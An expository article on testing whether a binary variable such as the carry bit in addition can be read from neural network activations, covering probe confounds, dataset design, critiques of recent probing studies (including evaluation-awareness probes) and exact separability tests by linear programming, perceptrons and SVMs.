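# Testing whether a binary variable can be read from a neural network's hidden activations

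## What a separability test asks, shown on the carry bit

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers and passes it to the next. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation, and each number in it is a unit, or neuron. In a language model, each layer computes one activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are correct, but nobody decides in advance what the units will stand for, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the layers between input and output contain.

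A separability test checks whether a network's hidden activations differ with a yes-or-no fact about the input. For a network that adds, one such fact is whether the units column produces a carry. In 47 + 85, the units digits sum to 12, so a 1 carries to the tens column, while in 42 + 85 they sum to only 7, so there is no carry from the units column. A researcher can run the network on thousands of such sums, record the activations at some layer, label each one "carry" or "no carry", and look for a rule that tells the two groups apart. The rule is usually a small classifier, called a probe, which the researcher trains on the recorded activations while the network itself stays frozen.

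The simplest probe computes one weighted sum. Write h for the activation, w for a list of weights with one weight per unit, and b for a constant. The probe's answer is "carry" when

w·h + b > 0

and "no carry" otherwise. The activations at which the sum is exactly zero form a hyperplane: a line if the layer has two units, a plane if it has three, and in general a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. A labelled set of activations is linearly separable when some hyperplane has all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other. A separability test is a search for such a hyperplane.

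### Where the linear probe came from

By about 2015, researchers were training classifiers on hidden activations, often to recover linguistic properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural networks' internals. The use of linear probes as a general measuring tool goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image-recognition network to predict the image's class from that layer alone, and they blocked the training signal so that the probes could not alter the network. They compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a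 merely local optimum.

In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw input got 99% of the validation images wrong and a probe on the last block got 31% wrong, with the error falling almost without interruption in between. The later layers cannot contain information about the image that the earlier layers lacked, because each layer computes its activation from the one before it (information theorists call this the data processing inequality). Alain and Bengio's explanation for the falling error is that the later layers have the information in a more usable form, which is what a linear probe measures. Similarly, a hex dump of a photograph of a lion contains everything the photograph does, but a person looking at it couldn't recognize the lion.

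The same thing happens in binary addition, on a scale small enough to check by hand.

### One column of a binary sum

A full adder is a circuit that adds one column of a binary sum. It takes three bits: a and b, the digits of the two numbers in that column, and c, the carry-in from the column to the right. Let s = a + b + c, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The adder outputs two bits. The carry-out is 1 when s ≥ 2, and the sum bit, the digit written under the column, is 1 when s is odd. Suppose for now that a layer has three units, which hold a, b and c. The eight possible activations are then the corners of a cube.

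The plane a + b + c = 1.5 separates the two values of the carry-out. The four corners with s = 0 or 1 lie on one side and the four with s = 2 or 3 lie on the other. The nearest corners are 0.5/√3, or about 0.29, from the plane.

No such plane separates the sum bit's values. It would require a score w₁a + w₂b + w₃c + t that is positive at the four odd corners (100, 010, 001, 111) and negative at the four even ones (000, 110, 101, 011). But the scores at the odd corners and the scores at the even corners both add up to 2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) + 4t, which cannot be both positive and negative.

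A probe can still get most of the sum bit's labels right, even though no plane separates them. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the probe's prediction matches the label, and the best plane gets six of the eight corners right, or 75%. Seven is impossible because the adding-up argument applies to each of two opposite faces of the cube, so every plane makes at least one mistake per face. One plane that gets six is the carry plane with its sides swapped, which predicts "odd" whenever s ≤ 1. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the probe ranks the inputs, not on where it draws the line. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. With −s as the score, this probe ranks 9 of the 16 odd–even pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.56. A researcher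 who saw only the 75% might report that the layer partly encodes the sum bit in linear form, when the probe has only picked up that "odd" and "no carry" tend to go together in these eight cases. For the carry-out, accuracy and AUROC are both 1.

### What a hidden layer changes

We now add a hidden layer of three units that count the inputs. The units are h₁ = [s ≥ 1], h₂ = [s ≥ 2] and h₃ = [s ≥ 3], where a bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false.

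| s | Number of inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Carry-out = h₂ | Sum bit = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum bit is now linearly separable, because the plane h₁ − h₂ + h₃ = 0.5 separates every odd case from every even one. A single unit, h₂, gives the carry-out, though the averages of h₁ and h₃ also differ between carries and non-carries.

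The hidden layer carries less information than its input. The activation (1, 1, 0) doesn't show which two of the three input bits were on. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the input carries 3 bits of information and the hidden layer about 1.81. A linear probe still does better on the hidden layer than on the input.

The sum bit is separable at this layer, but so is every other yes-or-no function of s. The eight inputs produce only four distinct hidden activations, and these four points do not lie in one plane, so some plane separates them however they are divided into two groups. For instance, whether s is exactly 2 is also a linear function of the activations (h₂ − h₃), although nobody designed the layer for that.

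Training alone can produce this arrangement. In their 1986 chapter *Learning Internal Representations*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained small networks on parity, which is whether the input contains an odd number of 1s. For three inputs, parity is the sum bit. The hidden units learned to count the 1s in the input, and their connections to the output alternated between positive and negative, as in h₁ − h₂ + h₃. The chapter also describes a minimal network for adding two two-bit numbers, in which the two hidden units represent the two carries.

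### A carry over many columns

In longer sums, a carry can still be computed from the digits with one weighted sum and one threshold, however many columns it passes through. This holds even for 999 + 1, where the 1 in the units column causes a carry in every column to its left.

Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let xᵢ and yᵢ be the digits of the two numbers in column i. The carry into column k is 1 exactly when

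(x₀ + y₀) + 10(x₁ + y₁) + … + 10ᵏ⁻¹(xₖ₋₁ + yₖ₋₁) ≥ 10ᵏ.

The left side is the sum of the numbers formed by the last k digits of each number. Each is below 10ᵏ, so their sum is below 2·10ᵏ, and the carry into column k is either 0 or 1. In 347 + 285, the last two digits give 47 + 85 = 132, which is at least 100, so a 1 carries into the hundreds column. In binary, powers of 2 replace powers of 10.

Chen, Oliveira and Servedio (2015), in *Addition is exponentially harder than counting for shallow monotone circuits*, study the function that is 1 when several N-bit numbers add up to at least 2ᴺ. For two numbers, this is the carry-out bit. They note that a single threshold gate computes the function, but with weights that grow exponentially in N. Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2022), in *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights*, write the comparison of two binary integers as one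 gate with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. Computing the carry is equivalent to such a comparison, because x + y is at least 2ᴺ exactly when x is larger than the number you get by flipping every bit of y.

The carry can be separable at a layer even if the network has not added the digits. Suppose each xᵢ and each yᵢ equals some weighted sum of the layer's units plus a constant. Then the left side of the inequality is also a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, so the carry into every column is separable at that layer. An input layer with ten units per digit, exactly one of which is on, meets this condition, so a network that only copied its input forward would pass the test at every layer.

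The margin, which is the gap between the hyperplane and the nearest activation, shrinks with distance. For the carry into the thousands column, g is the smallest difference in score between a sum that carries and one that does not.

- 995 + 4 does not carry and 995 + 5 does. Only the units digit of the second number has changed, by 1, so its weight is at least g.
- 950 + 49 does not carry and 950 + 50 does. The tens digit has gone up by 1 and the units digit down by 9, so the tens weight is at least 9g + g = 10g.
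- 500 + 499 does not carry and 500 + 500 does. By the same reasoning the hundreds weight is at least 90g + 9g + g = 100g.

The same holds for the digits of the first number. If the units hold the digits directly, the largest margin any hyperplane can achieve is about 0.35 for a carry that depends on one column, 0.035 for two columns and 0.0035 for three, while the digits still range from 0 to 9. Each further column divides the margin by roughly the base. Activations in a real network also vary with many things other than the digits, and a small amount of that variation is enough to obscure a margin of 0.0035.

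On random sums, a probe for the carry into the hundreds column can reach 95.5% accuracy while ignoring the units digits and using only the two tens digits. If the tens digits add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there is none. The units digits matter only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in one case out of ten. Answering "no carry" in those cases is wrong 45% of the time, so the probe is wrong on only 4.5% of all sums.

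### Separable, readable, used

A probe that succeeds on the carry can serve as evidence for three claims, and it does not support them equally well.

The weakest claim is that the recorded sample is separable, meaning that some hyperplane classifies every recorded activation correctly. This claim covers only those points, and it can be true for reasons unrelated to carrying. The adder's four hidden activations were separable under any labels. A few hundred sums in a layer with thousands of units are too, unless their activations happen to line up in some special way.

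The carry is readable if the probe also predicts it well on inputs that weren't used to fit the probe. A sample can be separable without the variable being readable. If we label a hundred sums by coin flip, a probe on a wide layer will separate them, but it will predict the labels of new sums only at chance. A variable can also be readable when the sample isn't separable, because a single stray activation among ten thousand ends separability but hardly changes the accuracy. Work on trained language models mostly measures readability. Examples are the carry probes in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which come close to 100% accuracy by layer 19, and those in *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which also target a continuous "carry potential".

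A low probe score is by itself only weak evidence that the activations don't encode a variable. The bits a, b and c completely determine the sum bit, yet no linear probe on them scores above 75%. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in it, the exact feature and the dataset. Their example is a 2023 experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75%, which looks like evidence against a linear encoding. Probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, reached 99%. Colour is the exclusive-or of "mine" and "black to move", so the researchers had in effect first probed for a sum bit.

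The network uses the carry if its output causally depends on its encoding of the carry. Probe accuracy can't establish this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an activation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They recommend treating a probe result as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the activations and observing the output. The adder is small enough to do this on paper. Suppose its only output is the sum bit, h₁ − h₂ + h₃. Forcing h₂ to zero flips the output for s = 2 from 0 to 1, so the network depends on h₂, which equals the carry-out, even though it isn't required to output the carry. Now add a fourth unit, also equal to [s ≥ 2], with no outgoing connections. Deleting this unit doesn't change the output, even though a probe can read the carry from it perfectly.

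## Choosing labels and inputs so that nothing else gives the answer away

A probe can pick up any difference between the two groups of activations, not just the one the researcher intended. For example, sums that carry tend to have larger digits than sums that don't, so a probe for the carry might only be reading the size of one digit. Researchers call such a property a confound, meaning that it correlates with the label in the data and could explain the probe's success. Most confounds come from the choice of labels and inputs, and they are much easier to avoid at that stage than to remove after the probe is fitted.

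### Which carry, and where

A label for carrying has to specify the column, because a sum can have more than one carry. In 47 + 85, for example, the units and tens columns both produce one. The researcher also has to choose a layer and, in a language model, a token. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, fitted a separate probe for every combination of variable, column, layer and token position in Olmo-3, an open language model. The positions were the end of the prompt, a point two-thirds of the way through the model's written working, and the token of the answer digit.

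The position matters because the carry is easier to work out once part of the answer is visible. Suppose the tens digits add up to 9. The tens digit of the result is then 9 if nothing came in from the units column and 0 if a 1 did, so that digit reveals whether the tens column carries. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which studies models that fill in the digits of an answer in any order, counts a carry as locally available if the column to the right settles it alone or if that column's correct answer digit is already visible. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, gives a general rule for avoiding this kind of leak: read activations only at tokens that come before anything that depends on the property. For a model that writes its answer from left to right, the last safe token is the one before the answer's first digit.

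Even at a safe token the network may already have worked out the digit it is about to write. *The Shape of Addition* distinguishes the raw sum r of a column's digits, the carry-in c and the result digit s, which satisfy

s = (r + c) mod 10.

When two numbers are added, the tens digit of the result (s) and the last digit of the sum of their tens digits (r) determine the carry into the tens column (c). In 47 + 85 = 132, r is 12, which ends in 2, and s is 3. Since 3 is larger than 2, a 1 must have been carried. Checking whether s is larger than the last digit of r fails only when r ends in 9 and a 1 is carried, which happens in 4.5% of random sums. So if a layer represents s and the last digit of r, a linear probe can read c from it with 95.5% accuracy, even if nothing in the layer represents c separately.

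Holding the result digit fixed doesn't solve this problem. *The Shape of Addition* found that final-layer activations for the same output digit split into groups by carry-in, so a 3 reached without a carry has different activations from a 3 reached with a carry of 1. But the first comes from a raw sum ending in 3 and the second from a raw sum ending in 2, so the raw sum distinguishes the groups just as well as the carry does.

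### What random digits give away

If each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the units column has 100 equally likely digit pairs, and 45 of them add up to 10 or more. The units column therefore produces a carry in 45% of sums, and a probe that always answers "no carry" is right 55% of the time.

The tens column carries if its digits add up to at least 10 (45% of sums), or if they add up to 9 and a 1 comes in (10% × 45% = 4.5%), for a total of 49.5%. Diaconis and Fulman (2008), in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix*, prove the general formula. When n random numbers in base b are added, the expected carry out of the j-th column from the right is

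(n − 1)/2 · (1 − 1/bʲ).

When two numbers are added, the carry is 0 or 1, so the expected carry equals the probability of a carry. For the units column and the next two columns, this probability is 45%, 49.5% and 49.95% in decimal, and 25%, 37.5% and 43.75% in binary. When three numbers are added, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2. Far from the units column, these values have probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so a probe that always outputs "1" scores about 67%, compared with 33% if the three values were equally likely.

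A single operand digit gives away a lot more than the base rate. If one units digit is x, the other has to be at least 10 − x for a carry, which is true of exactly x of its ten possible values. The chance of a carry is therefore x/10. The best rule based on x alone answers "carry" when x is 6 or more and "no carry" when it is 4 or less, and it can answer either way at 5. Its accuracy, from x = 0 to x = 9, is

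(1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9)/10 = 75%.

The units digit of the result predicts the carry equally well. Of the ten digit pairs that give a result digit s, 9 − s involve a carry, so a carry is likely when s is small and unlikely when s is large. The same averaging gives 75% again. A probe that scores 75% on the carry out of the units column may therefore be detecting only one digit.

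In the tens column, the equivalent shortcut is to ignore the units digits, which gives the right carry 95.5% of the time, as shown earlier. Language models may take this shortcut. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) hypothesizes that a model writing an answer from left to right predicts the carry from only one digit ahead. If so, a carry probe could reach 95.5% accuracy on a network that never passes a carry through a column.

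A test of carry propagation therefore has to use sums whose tens digits add up to 9. In these sums, the tens digits don't reveal whether there is a carry, and always answering "no carry" scores 55%. Overall accuracy hides the gap between these sums and the rest. Someone who knows both tens digits and one of the units digits gets 75% on these sums and 100% on the others, which is 97.5% overall. In a random sample of 10,000 sums, only about 1,000 have tens digits that add up to 9, and about 100 have tens digits and hundreds digits that each add up to 9, so the researcher should generate these cases deliberately.

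The sums also need variety. When Dalton scored the model's answers, sums in which a carry runs through every column were the easiest, with 96.8–100% correct across three versions of the model. The hardest were "carry distractors", whose digits suggest carries without forming a long chain (65.6–73.8%). One of the long-chain sums was 9999 + 1, the only four-digit equation from that set that also appeared in the model's public post-training data. A model can answer such a sum by recognizing it. Using 4 + 5 or 3 + 6 in the middle columns, as well as 9 + 0, makes recognition less likely.

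### Balancing, crossing and matching

The simplest remedy is balancing, which means using equal numbers of sums with and without a carry. *Addition in Four Movements* used a separate balanced dataset for each digit position, so chance accuracy was 50% for each. Balancing removes the advantage of always giving the more common answer, but the digits can still help predict the label. In a balanced set of units-column carries, one operand digit is enough to predict the label with 75% accuracy.

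Balancing one property of a dataset can unbalance another. Dalton balanced the number of carries per problem. Suppose four-digit sums with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 carries are equally common, and the carries are equally likely to fall in any of the columns. Two given columns then match, with both carrying or neither carrying, in two-thirds of the sums, whereas neighbouring columns match in only 55% of random sums. A probe that is meant to read the tens carry but actually reads the units carry would therefore be about 12 percentage points more accurate on the balanced dataset than on random sums.

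Crossing is a stronger remedy. The researcher makes each value of the rival variable equally common under both labels, so that the rival alone cannot predict the label. To cross the carry with the first number's units digit, for example, the researcher would include equal numbers of carries and non-carries for each digit from 1 to 9 and leave out 0, which never produces a carry.

No dataset can make a carry independent of both units digits at once. Units digits that carry add up to at least 10 and those that don't add up to at most 9, so the average total is higher in the carry group. At least one of the two digits must therefore be higher on average in that group. The same argument applies to longer carries if the digits are weighted by place value. The researcher can only choose which digits differ between the groups, and by how much.

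The table shows how well the best rule can do with a single digit, for the carry out of the units column.

| Dataset | First operand digit | Second operand digit | Result digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Equal numbers of carries and non-carries | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| First operand digit crossed with the carry | 50% | 86% | 86% |
| Result digit crossed with the carry | 86% | 86% | 50% |
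| Pairs that add up to 9 and 10 | 56% | 50% | 100% |

Balancing the first operand digit across examples with and without a carry makes the second digit a better predictor of the carry than it was before, because the second digit then accounts for more of the difference between the two groups.

The last row is a matched design. The researcher builds pairs of inputs that differ in the label and in as little else as possible, such as 47 + 52 = 99 and 48 + 52 = 100. Only one digit of the prompt changes, and it changes by 1, so each operand digit alone reveals almost nothing about the label. The two units digits together still reveal it, since 7 + 2 is 9 and 8 + 2 is 10. The drawback is that the result changes completely. Dalton made the opposite choice for an experiment on whether the model uses the carry, with pairs in which only one digit of the answer should change. For example, 347 + 215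 = 562 has a carry into the tens column and 341 + 211 = 552 does not. The results differ only in the tens digit, but the units digits of the operands add up to 12 and 2. Matching on the operands suits a probe at the end of the prompt, but matching on the result is better if the concern is that the probe reads the result.

The training and test sets should also share no operand pairs, and keeping whole sums separate may not be enough. Dalton's probe data had 192 training and 192 test sums with no problem in common. But only 100 pairs of units digits exist, and 192 random sums cover about 85% of them. A probe for the units carry could therefore memorize which digit pairs carry and be tested mostly on pairs from its training set. The researcher can prevent this by holding out digit pairs instead of whole sums, together with their reversals (7 + 5 and 5 + 7). Cross-condition tests are stricter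 because they hold out whole values of another variable. The researcher should also check for duplicates. In the set Dalton used to score answers, the 128 problems at each length included only 98 distinct equations.

The balance needs to hold in the data that reach the probe, and filtering can undo it. Dalton kept only the runs in which the model finished its answer, which left 125 training and 116 test sums out of 192 each for the final version of the model. This probably removed more long sums than short ones. In the set used for scoring answers, the same model finished under both prompts on all 128 two-digit sums but on only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums.

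### When the label and its source coincide

In studies of language, the inputs often come from existing datasets, and one dataset may supply all the examples of one class. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined such a design in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They probed the language model Qwen3-14B for three types of reasoning: deduction (applying rules), induction (generalizing from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation). Each type had 250 questions from its own benchmark, with LogiQA 2.0 used for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction.

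A linear probe on the last token of the prompt reached 100% accuracy in cross-validation at layer 32 of 40. This does not show that the model represents types of reasoning separately, because the labels for reasoning type and benchmark differ only in name. A probe trained to predict the benchmark therefore also reached 100%. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject, and αNLI offers two answer options where the others offer four. Leaving out αNLI barely lowered the score, so the number of options was not the only clue.

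Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format. They fitted a regression that predicts the activations from each question's benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the predictions from the activations. A probe for the type of reasoning scored about 33.5% on the remainder, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that format explains the entire separation.

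This doesn't follow. One of the features they regressed out was the benchmark, and the benchmark is the label. An ordinary regression on a set of category indicators predicts the average activation of each category, so subtracting the prediction gives every class the same average, namely zero. Logistic regression, the kind of probe they used, can't do anything with such data. When its weights are all zero, the slope of its loss depends only on the differences between the class averages. If these differences are zero the slope is zero, and because the problem is convex, zero weights are then the best solution. The probe gives the same answer for every input. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the prediction slightly, so their class averages would be nearly equal instead of exactly equal.)

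Suppose all the full adder's carry examples came from one file and all the others from a second file. The hidden unit h₂ equals the carry-out, so regressing out the file subtracts 1 from h₂ in the first group and 0 in the second. This leaves 0 everywhere and erases the carry signal from h₂. A score at chance after this step would therefore be consistent with either a network that encoded only format or one that encoded the label perfectly.

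Sahoo and colleagues concede that including the benchmark may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version without it to future work. That version would also have problems, because the number of options still completely separates abduction from the other two types, and response length could depend on how the model reasons. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. This is puzzling, because answering "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four would get 500 of the 750 questions right, or 66.7%.

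They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they take as a sign that the model largely uses one strategy. This is only nine points above chance, but with hundreds of questions the gap is well outside sampling error, although the subject matter of the questions could also produce it.

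Their remaining evidence comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They added the difference between two class averages at layer 32, on at most 15 questions that the model had previously got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. They found no sign that the direction matters, but they had little chance of finding one, because the smallest possible p-value with 20 random directions is 1/21, or 0.048. The chosen direction would have had to beat all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

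The study is still a good warning that 100% accuracy in this design is no evidence that the activations represent types of reasoning, because a representation of the benchmark could give the same result. It doesn't show that the activations represent only format. Testing that would require inputs whose labels can't be predicted from their source, such as several types of reasoning within one benchmark, which Sahoo and colleagues also suggest.

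### Crossing format with the label

Studies of test-awareness, meaning whether a language model represents the difference between being tested and being used, have made some progress on this problem. Test questions usually have numbered options and a fixed layout, so a probe could succeed by detecting only this format.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all four combinations of prompt type (test or ordinary request) and format (benchmark or casual). The tests in benchmark format came from three standard benchmarks, and the casual ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. The casual tests were opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue test set. The ordinary requests in benchmark format were ShareGPT requests that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions.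 The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Requests, casual format | Requests, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual requests only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The top row shows convincingly that a probe trained in the usual way looks nearly perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, but follows format wherever format and purpose disagree. Neither length nor tone explains the result, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the original tests and requests, and rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. She also found a second confound, which had hidden part of the effect of format. Some of the rewritten requests contained answers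 that the rewriting model had filled in by mistake. The probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before she removed these, and 94–95% afterwards.

The bottom row is weaker evidence than it appears. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites it as recovering "a genuine context signal", but a probe that recognizes material from ShareGPT would produce the same numbers, because both kinds of request come from ShareGPT and neither kind of test does. Devbunova removed the link between format and label but not the one between source and label. The prompts used to evaluate the probe also came from the same four groups as the training prompts, so the experiment could not show whether the probe was detecting context or source.

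Matched pairs can keep the source of the inputs from giving away the label. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts and evaluates it on four separate datasets. Both prompts in a pair present the same task, one as a request for help and the other with wording that indicates a test, such as a mention of a benchmark. They share their topic, style and length, but they still differ in the wording that indicates a test, so the probe may be detecting test-related words. The digit that changes between 47 + 52 and 48 + 52 poses the same problem, because inputs with different labels must differ in some way.

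### Measuring what the surface gives away

If some surface difference is unavoidable, a researcher can at least measure how well it predicts the label. Braun does this when testing for benchmark contamination, which means that a model's training data included test items. A probe distinguishes the suspect items from reference items believed to be absent from the training data. Braun also trains a classifier on properties of the text that don't depend on what the model memorized: which tokens occur, short character sequences, counts such as length and punctuation, and the probability a different model assigns to the text. He calls the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy the excess separability.

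The surface classifier alone scored 0.855–0.856 on WikiMIA, a widely used dataset of Wikipedia texts divided by date, because texts about older and newer events differ in topic and vocabulary. A probe's success on WikiMIA is therefore not evidence of memorization. On parts of the Pile, a training corpus whose held-out portion comes from the same sources, the classifier scored 0.490–0.521, about chance.

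Braun reports the excess over the surface classifier's accuracy but rejects it as a test statistic, because it depends on how many features that classifier has. With a fixed number of examples, a classifier with more features finds its separating direction less accurately. In simulations without contamination, increasing the surface classifier's features from 96 to 1,200 lowered its accuracy from 0.652 to 0.570, and the share of runs in which the largest excess across layers gave a false alarm rose from 3% to 99%. He instead tests the shape of the accuracy curve across layers, which doesn't depend on the surface classifier's score, and corrects for the shape that surface differences alone would produce.

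Braun's correction also had a problem, because it relied on a random split of the reference items and its value varied more from split to split than the test allowed for. He applied the test to models from earlier work whose training data included a random half of a benchmark's test questions. One of four comparisons gave p = 0.0075, oddly for the model that had seen the questions 7 times and not for the one that had seen them 50 times. With the variation between splits included, p rose to 0.0745, and he declined to report contamination.

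Comparing accuracies cannot work for the carry. A linear classifier given all the digits predicts the carry perfectly, so no probe can do better.

One way to separate features that occur together is to predict the activations from the features, rather than the features from the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) does this with a list of features, then drops one at a time and measures how much worse the prediction gets. A feature that merely accompanies another adds nothing once the other is in the list. The paper applies this method to speech models and to BERT, a text model, where grammatical category and word identity are hard to separate because many words almost always belong to one category. It found that each kind of information contributed something the other didn't.

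The method can distinguish a layer that copies the two units digits from one that has a unit equal to the carry, even though a linear probe reads the carry perfectly from both. Suppose the first layer uses ten hidden units to copy each digit. The digits predict its activations completely, so adding the carry to the list of features improves nothing. In the second layer, the variance of the carry unit is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. When either digit is x, the chance of a carry is x/10, so each digit accounts for 0.0825 of the variance. The digits' separate effects add up to two-thirds of the variance, and the carry is needed to account for the rest.

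The list of features still has to include the serious alternatives to the carry. A unit that encodes the result digit would also vary in a way that the separate operand digits can't fully predict, and if the list omits the result digit, the method will wrongly attribute some of that variation to the carry. The method also can't separate source from label in a design where the two coincide, because dropping either feature changes nothing as long as the other remains.

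## Testing whether a sample is exactly separable

Whether any hyperplane separates a labelled set of activations is a question with an exact answer. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the activations, with yᵢ = +1 for a carry and yᵢ = −1 for no carry. The researcher looks for weights w and a constant b such that

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it well. Any solution that satisfies the constraints is enough, so the objective is the constant 0.

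Separation only requires the left side to be greater than 0, but solvers can't work with strict inequalities. Requiring at least 1 instead doesn't rule out any separable sample, because if some w and b make every left side positive, multiplying both by a large enough number raises every left side to at least 1. For the full adder's carry, the plane a + b + c = 1.5 gives values of at least 0.5, so doubling w and b is enough, which gives w = (2, 2, 2) and b = −3.

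*On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) applies this program to all 45 pairs of digits in a standard image collection, using a few lines of Python. The solver returns w and b if a pair is separable and the status "infeasible" if it is not. In the training images, 38 pairs were separable, and the seven inseparable pairs included 3–5 and 4–9. With about 12,000 images per pair and 784 pixels per image, the solver took 6 to 14 seconds on separable pairs and 16 to 25 seconds on the others.

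### Why infeasibility is a proof

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Two classes are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet.

If the hulls share a point, that point is a weighted average of carry activations, which all score at least 1, so it must also score at least 1. It is also a weighted average of non-carry activations, which all score at most −1, so it must score at most −1. No w and b can satisfy both conditions. Conversely, if the hulls don't meet, the classes are separated by the hyperplane halfway between the closest pair of points, one from each hull, and at right angles to the line that joins them.

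The weights that produce a shared point are therefore a certificate of non-separability, which anyone can check without trusting the solver. *On the combinatorics of the 2-class classification problem* (2017) writes the conditions as

Σ λᵢxᵢ (carries) = Σ λⱼxⱼ (non-carries),

where every weight λ is at least 0 and the weights in each class add up to 1. Finding such weights is itself a linear program.

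For the full adder's sum bit, four of the eight inputs are enough for a certificate, because the odd corners 100 and 010 and the even corners 000 and 110 both average to (½, ½, 0). A certificate for a layer with d units never needs more than d + 2 activations, because the conditions amount to d + 2 equations. With 128 units, that is at most 130 activations, however large the dataset.

Sometimes two activations are enough to show that a sample is not separable. In a language model that reads from left to right, the activation at 47 is the same in 47 + 52 as in 47 + 85, because the model hasn't reached the second number yet. Only the second sum has a carry from the units column, so the carry cannot be separable at 47.

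### The perceptron and the support vector machine

The perceptron is an older way to look for a separating hyperplane. It starts with w = 0 and b = 0 and goes through the activations in turn. Whenever yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is 0 or less, it adds yᵢxᵢ to w and yᵢ to b. It stops after a full pass with no corrections, which happens only if the sample is separable.

If the sample isn't separable, the perceptron runs forever. Hajnal points out that a run that hasn't halted doesn't show whether the sample is separable, because the number of steps needed is usually unknown in advance. For a separable sample, a classical bound limits the number of corrections to (R/γ)², where R is the length of the longest activation after appending a constant 1, and γ is the margin of a separating hyperplane in that extended space. For units that hold the digits directly, measured from their midpoint of 4.5, the bound is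 about 370 corrections for a carry that depends on one column, 66,000 for two columns and 9.9 million for three. A researcher who stops early could easily mistake a carry that depends on several columns for a non-separable one.

A variant that goes back to John von Neumann does stop on non-separable data. According to *Margins, Kernels and Non-linear Smoothed Perceptrons* (2015), it takes at most 1/ε² iterations to find weights that satisfy the certificate's equation to within ε. This approximate certificate rules out only margins larger than ε.

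The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) keeps the constraints of the linear program but minimizes ½‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This gives the separating hyperplane with the largest margin, 1/‖w‖. For the full adder's carry, w = (2, 2, 2) has length √12, which gives the margin of 0.29 found earlier. *Combinatorial optimization of the coefficient of determination* (2024) uses an equivalent method, which computes the smallest distance between the two hulls. The margin is half that distance, and a distance of zero means the hulls meet.

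Most software packages offer the soft-margin SVM instead, which allows errors but penalizes them with a weight C. Researchers often set C very high to approximate the hard-margin version.

| Method | Result on a separable sample | Result on a non-separable sample |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | A separating hyperplane | "Infeasible"; a certificate exists |
| Perceptron | A separating hyperplane, eventually | Never halts |
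| Hard-margin SVM | The separating hyperplane with the largest margin | "Infeasible"; a certificate exists |
| Soft-margin SVM with large C | Usually a separating hyperplane | A hyperplane that makes errors |

If a soft-margin SVM makes no errors on the sample, the sample is linearly separable. If it makes a few errors, the sample may still be separable, because the solver may have stopped before finding a separating hyperplane. Hajnal chose a linear program for this reason.

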